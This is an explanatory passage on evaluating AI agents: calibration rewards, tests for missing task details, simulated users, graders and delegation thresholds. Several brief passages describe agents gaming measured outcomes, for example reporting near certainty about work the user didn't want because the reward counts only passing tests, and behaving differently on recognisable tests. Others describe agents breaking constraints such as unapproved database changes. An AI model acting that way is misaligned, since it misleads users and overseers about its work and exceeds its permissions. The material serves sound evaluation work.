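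The Brier reward can fix calibration without improving discrimination, because p depends on what the agent is able to tell about a task. An agent that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones does best by giving its overall success rate every time. The table shows three agents that each succeed on 40% of their tasks:

| Estimates | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.60 |
| 40% on every task | 0.76 |
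| 70% on half the tasks and 10% on the other half, both accurate | 0.85 |

An agent can get from 0.60 to 0.76 just by lowering every estimate. To reach 0.85, it has to distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it won't. The reward encourages it to look for signs of the difference, but those signs may not exist, or the agent may be unable to recognize them.

### What agents learn from their results

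*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applied this kind of reward to agents that estimate their chance of success at every step. In the main experiment, a small Qwen model did household tasks in a text-based game, with six attempts at each training task. The reward compared every estimate with the final outcome of that attempt. There were four versions of this reward, and each also included a term that affected how spread out the estimates were. The table gives the range of their results on new tasks:

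| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 48% | 8–16% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC, first three steps, within the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts had more steps. An agent that always reported 5.7% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.054, about as good as the trained agents'. The paper acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning this overall rate.

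The agents did become somewhat better at ranking. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest estimates, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts after training, up from 49%. The agents also recognized sooner which tasks they were likely to fail, which could help a user decide which tasks to hand over. The AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 before training to between 0.64 and 0.70 afterwards. The training didn't lower the agents' success rate.

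The agents didn't detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This comparison used only 7 to 13 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, so it could have missed a small improvement. In a second text game, a trained agent got better at this in its first few steps. But training also made that agent report its estimates in the required format more often, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. On simulated shopping tasks, the agents succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison.

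The paper also warns that an agent's estimates can look informative just because failed attempts take longer. A rule that always rates earlier steps above later ones, without using the estimates, had an AUROC of 0.75 across all the steps of attempts at the same task. The agent's estimates had an AUROC of 0.65 before training and between 0.61 and 0.69 after.

A step counter can't replace the agent's estimates, though, because it is useless at the start and can't distinguish two attempts that have both reached step 10. When the paper compared only steps with the same number, the untrained agent's estimates still had an AUROC of 0.63, so they contained some information that the counter didn't. But an evaluator who pools all the steps and reports only the agent's AUROC may overestimate the agent's foresight, because that score can partly reflect how long each attempt has run.

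A Brier reward also makes an agent honest only about the outcome the developer measures. If that outcome is passing tests, the agent can learn to report near certainty about work the user didn't want. The estimate would cover the user's intent only if the developer scored it against whether the user got what they wanted.

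## How can an agent be tested for reliable claims of understanding?

A team can give an agent the same tasks with and without a detail it needs, then compare what the agent claims, asks and delivers. The comparison shows how often the agent starts work on an incomplete request as if it were complete. To apply the result to its own work, the team also needs to know roughly how many of its real requests are complete.

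### A test that a team could run

Past tasks make good material, because somebody still knows what the person wanted.

1. **Write the intended task in full.** For the results page, that means numbered links, 20 results per page, the address of the service that counts the results, and no database changes without approval. The person who made the original request should confirm the description.
2. **Make a matched incomplete version.** Remove one detail and leave the rest alone, as AM-Bench does for goals, context and constraints. Trinh and colleagues require each missing detail to have one clear answer that the agent can't find or guess. A few versions should break that rule and leave the detail in a project file, so that searching is the right response.
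3. **Record the agent's claim before work starts.** Ask one copy of the agent to restate the task and estimate its chance of success, and give the request to another copy that does the work. Li and colleagues separated the two copies in SWE-Clar because a question can reveal a missing requirement. A request for an estimate might also prompt the agent to look for gaps.
4. **Let the agent ask.** Someone with the full description answers what the agent asks and volunteers nothing. A question counts if it targets the missing detail and comes before any step that depends on it.
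5. **Score completion and constraints separately.** An agent that builds the page links but changes the database without approval passes on completion and fails on constraints.
6. **Run every version at least three times**, each time in a fresh session.

Repeating each test matters because an agent's average success rate can hide inconsistency. On AM-Bench's incomplete requests, Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash had a slightly higher average success rate than GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 succeeded in all three runs on 12.3% of the requests, compared with 11.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

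The team should also test the agent with the harness, instructions and permissions it will have in real work. In the same experiment, switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on incomplete requests by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The team should therefore test again after an update to the model or the harness.

### How often is a silent start justified?

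Suppose a team tests an agent on 100 complete and 100 incomplete requests:

| | Asked a question | Started without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Complete requests | 10 | 90 |
| Incomplete requests | 55 | 45 |

The agent asked needless questions on 10% of the complete requests and missed the gap in 45% of the incomplete ones. It made the right choice in 145 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 72.5%.

In real work, the user doesn't know which requests are complete and sees only that the agent has started. If starting without a question counts as a claim that the request is complete, the agent made that claim 135 times and was right 90 times (67%).

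But the team chose to make half the test requests complete. Suppose that only 20% of the team's real requests are complete. Out of 100, the agent would start without asking on 18 of the 20 complete requests and 36 of the 80 incomplete ones. Its claim to understand would be right in 18 of those 54 cases, or 33%, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

In general, let q be the share of requests that are complete, f the rate of needless questions and m the rate of missed gaps. The share of silent starts that are justified is

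q(1 − f) / [q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m].

This agent stays silent on 90% of complete requests and 45% of incomplete ones, so its silence doubles the odds that a request is complete. If the odds were 1 to 4 beforehand, they become 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

| Share of requests that are complete | Silent starts that are justified | Agent's accuracy | Accuracy of an agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
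| 20% | 33% | 62% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 72.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 89% | 83% | 20% |

Accuracy is misleading for the same reason. When most requests are incomplete, an agent that always asks scores higher than this one, even though its questions don't show which requests have gaps. A team should report the two error rates and calculate the other measures for its own mix of complete and incomplete requests.

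The error rates also depend on what kind of information is missing. Suppose 50 of the incomplete test requests lacked a goal and 50 lacked a constraint, and the agent asked for the missing information in 40 of the first group and 15 of the second. It missed 45% of the gaps in the test, but it would miss 60% in real use if 80% of the gaps there were missing constraints. If 20% of real requests were complete, only 27% of the agent's decisions to start without asking would be justified.

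Logs of real work don't record this mix of complete and incomplete requests. Baumann and colleagues label some users in SWE-chat "vague requesters", but the label describes a whole session, and an agent could have found some of the missing details in the project. A team could instead pick 100 recent requests at random and ask the people who wrote them what they had in mind. If 20 are complete, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. The share of silent starts that are justified could then be anywhere from 23% to 45%, even if the test had measured the agent's error rates perfectly.

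### Did the agent misunderstand, or was the task too hard?

To measure how many failures come from missing information, the team can give the same agent the full task descriptions and compare the results. Suppose the agent completes 75 of 100 tasks with full descriptions, 30 with incomplete requests when nobody answers its questions, and 55 when someone does. Missing information then accounts for 45 failures. Asking questions lets the agent complete 25 of those tasks, and better questions could let it complete up to 20 more. The 25 tasks it fails even with full descriptions need a more capable agent, or perhaps better tests.

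On HiL-Bench's database tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally able when they had full information, solving 86.0% and 88.7%. When they had to ask for what was missing, GPT-5.4 solved 17.3% and Gemini solved 35.3%. Most of that difference between the models must come from how they handled the missing information.

One pair of runs can't show whether the missing information affected an agent's success on a task. If the agent has a 50% chance of success with either version, it will pass the complete version and fail the incomplete one a quarter of the time by chance. It will also do the reverse a quarter of the time, so the team should compare totals across tasks or repeat the runs.

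An agent can also misread a full description. If it fails a task and its copy's restatement from step 3 was also wrong, the agent probably misunderstood the task. If the restatement was correct, the problem is more likely to be in the execution.

### What should a stated confidence beat?

An agent's success estimates are useful only if they give the team information that simpler predictors don't. The simplest predictor uses the agent's average success rate as the estimate for every task. If the agent's own estimates have a worse Brier score than this baseline, the team would get better predictions from the average.

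Predictions based on task length are harder for an agent to beat than a constant prediction. If an agent succeeds on 30 of the 50 shortest tasks and 10 of the 50 longest, predicting 60% for short tasks and 20% for long ones gives a Brier score of 0.20, better than the 0.24 from predicting 40% every time. The length-based predictions also have an AUROC of 0.71. Many of the agents in earlier experiments had lower AUROCs than that, though length might have predicted their results less well than in this invented example.

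Other candidates are the type of task, the number of files involved, and how often other models succeed on the same task. For estimates made during the work, the number of steps taken so far is another. The team should fit these predictions on one batch of tasks and compare them with the agent's estimates on another, since a rule fitted to the test tasks will look more accurate than it is.

An agent's estimates may add useful information even if they predict success less accurately than task length does. To check, the team can look only at short tasks and see whether the agent gave higher estimates to the ones it completed. The team can also compare its estimates for complete and incomplete versions of the same request. An agent that gives both versions 85% hasn't taken the missing information into account.

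### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Using language models to play the user and answer the agent's questions is convenient, but an agent can perform better or worse with them than with people. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 real coding sessions with new agents and simulated users. A language model then labeled the simulated users' mistakes. The table gives the share of replays with at least one mistake of each kind.

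| How the simulated user worked | Made a request too early | Requested extra work | Went along passively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew all the user's goals | 78% | 64% | 2% |
| Played a terse colleague with a list of requirements | 53% | 70% | 3% |
| Followed a script based on the user's real messages | 13% | 45% | 96% |
| Tracked the user's goals and what had led to each one | 33% | 52% | 6% |

A simulated user weakens a test of understanding most by revealing requirements too early. If the user mentions an approval rule before the agent asks about it, the test can't show whether the agent would have missed it. A passive user causes the opposite problem, because the agent can build an unwanted feature, such as infinite scroll, without hearing an objection.

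The scripted user came from *SWE-Together* (2026), which scored it on how well it made the real user's requests and stayed within their scope. The scores were fairly steady, at 0.68 to 0.72, but evidently didn't capture how passive the scripted user was. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared another simulated developer's follow-up messages with real ones. About 60% contained all the real developer's requirements, 30% contained some, and 11% contained none.

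Simulated users can also do part of the agent's job. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who complained that a screen overlay was "just like not updating". The simulated version of this user identified a programming mistake and told the agent which calls to fix. In another case, a user wanted a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the image files and the other only wrote prompts for generating them, but the simulated user called both "perfect".

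Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users underestimated an agent's success on some customer-service tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with 39.0% of the participants. Some of these errors are probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by those same simulated runs, with only five per task, and extreme results tend to move toward the middle when someone repeats the test.

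Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then checking the conclusions by having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Those people should resemble the agent's real users. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of the speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the speakers of African American Vernacular English.

### Are the incomplete versions too obvious?

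Some incomplete requests still read as complete. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes "Find me all users" without the age range. An agent that lists every user has followed the shorter request exactly.

Pu and colleagues removed such cases from LHAW because they are valid new tasks. In one of its three sources, they removed 18 of 233 candidate requests for this reason. That makes sense for a benchmark that scores agents, since an agent can't be expected to guess the age range. But a person who forgets to include the age range will still get the wrong list, so excluding these cases makes the test easier than real work. A team could keep them and report them separately, as a measure of risk to the user rather than of the agent's skill.

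The team should also mix deletions with vague phrases, and copy the way its own users write.

### Can a language model grade the results?

Evaluators should rely on automated tests as much as possible, but they should also check the tests. For each SWE-Clar task, Li and colleagues wrote a second correct program that worked differently and a program with one deliberate mistake. The tests had to accept the correct program and reject the faulty one.

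A language model can grade explanations and judge whether a question targeted the gap. Agreement with people doesn't show that it grades well, because people may be judging something else. *GAUGE* (2026) found that people's satisfaction with customer-service agents was unrelated to whether the agents had completed the task. A grader that matched people's satisfaction perfectly could therefore still rank the agents wrongly.

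Zhou and colleagues' participants also disagreed with the benchmark's automatic check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants may have been wrong, because they were playing a role and could have overlooked an incorrect database entry. But auditors have also found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks. When GPT-5.1 graded the same conversations, it was slightly stricter than people about completion and rated the agent as much more humanlike.

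Planting known mistakes is a good way to test a grader. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work or dropping the real user's constraints. Three existing sets of measures detected five or six of the ten, and a fourth detected none. Their own set detected all ten, although they had chosen the faults themselves. Its best measure separated individual faulty conversations from ordinary simulated ones with an AUROC of only 0.62. A team could run a similar test on a small scale by giving its grader 20 wrong restatements mixed with 20 right ones.

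### How many tasks are enough?

With 100 tasks, the margin of error is wide. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of SWE-Clar's projects (95% interval: 58% to 76%), and Claude Opus 5 passed 63% (53% to 72%). In the worked example, the missed-gap rate was 45%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 55%.

A team that runs each of 100 tasks three times still has a sample of only 100 tasks. Repeats average out the luck of each run, but the team may still have picked unusually easy tasks. If it treats the runs as separate tasks, its confidence intervals will be too narrow.

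Comparing two setups requires fewer tasks when both are tested on the same ones. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 30 projects only when it asked questions before coding and 7 only when it asked them throughout. Even with 100 projects, that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

### What if the agent learns to ask on every test?

An agent may learn to recognize the style of a clarification test and ask questions there that it wouldn't ask in ordinary work. This is plausible because models trained only on incomplete requests tend to ask too many questions, but it's unclear how often it happens.

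HiL-Bench only partly tests whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions. Its main measure is an F1 score, so an agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of a task's five gaps scores 14.5%. But every task in the benchmark has gaps, so an agent that always asks a few well-aimed questions could score highly and still bother users whose requests are complete.

Matched complete versions expose that habit. The team should also keep its tasks private, as Trinh and colleagues do with 100 of their 300, and replace them occasionally. It could also add a few unmarked test requests to the normal work queue. If the agent asks about 55% of the gaps in the official test but only 20% of those in the queue, the team should plan around the lower figure.

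### From test results to delegation

For reversible work, the team needs to know how often the agent does what the user wanted when it starts without asking. This can differ from how often those requests were complete, because the agent sometimes guesses missing details correctly. Suppose the agent from the worked example succeeds on 75% of the complete requests it starts without asking and 30% of the incomplete ones. If 80% of the team's requests are complete, the agent succeeds on 70% of all the requests it starts without asking. If only 20% are complete, it succeeds on 45%.

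Given the time savings and losses in the earlier pagination example, delegation saves time on average when the agent succeeds on more than 60% of tasks. The team whose requests are mostly complete can let the agent start on its own and review the result. The other team should write fuller requests or approve a plan before the agent starts.

Irreversible work needs much stronger evidence than a 100-task test can give. If an agent breaks no constraints in 100 independent tasks, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would have a 78% chance of breaking at least one constraint over the next 50 tasks. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a violation, and those tasks would have to closely resemble the real work.

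| Test result | Reversible work | Irreversible work |
|---|---|---|
| Most silent starts succeed and the agent keeps to constraints | Let it start alone and review the result | Let it prepare the action, and have a person approve the exact target |
| It does well with full descriptions but misses gaps | Approve a plan or sample output first | State the target and the limits in full, and have a person approve each action |
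| It often fails even with full descriptions | Give it small pieces that are easy to check | Don't delegate |

After a good result, the team can therefore supervise the reversible steps less closely, while the harness still blocks the irreversible ones until someone approves them. If the agent seriously violates a constraint in the test, the team should restrict its permissions, even when its average score is high.
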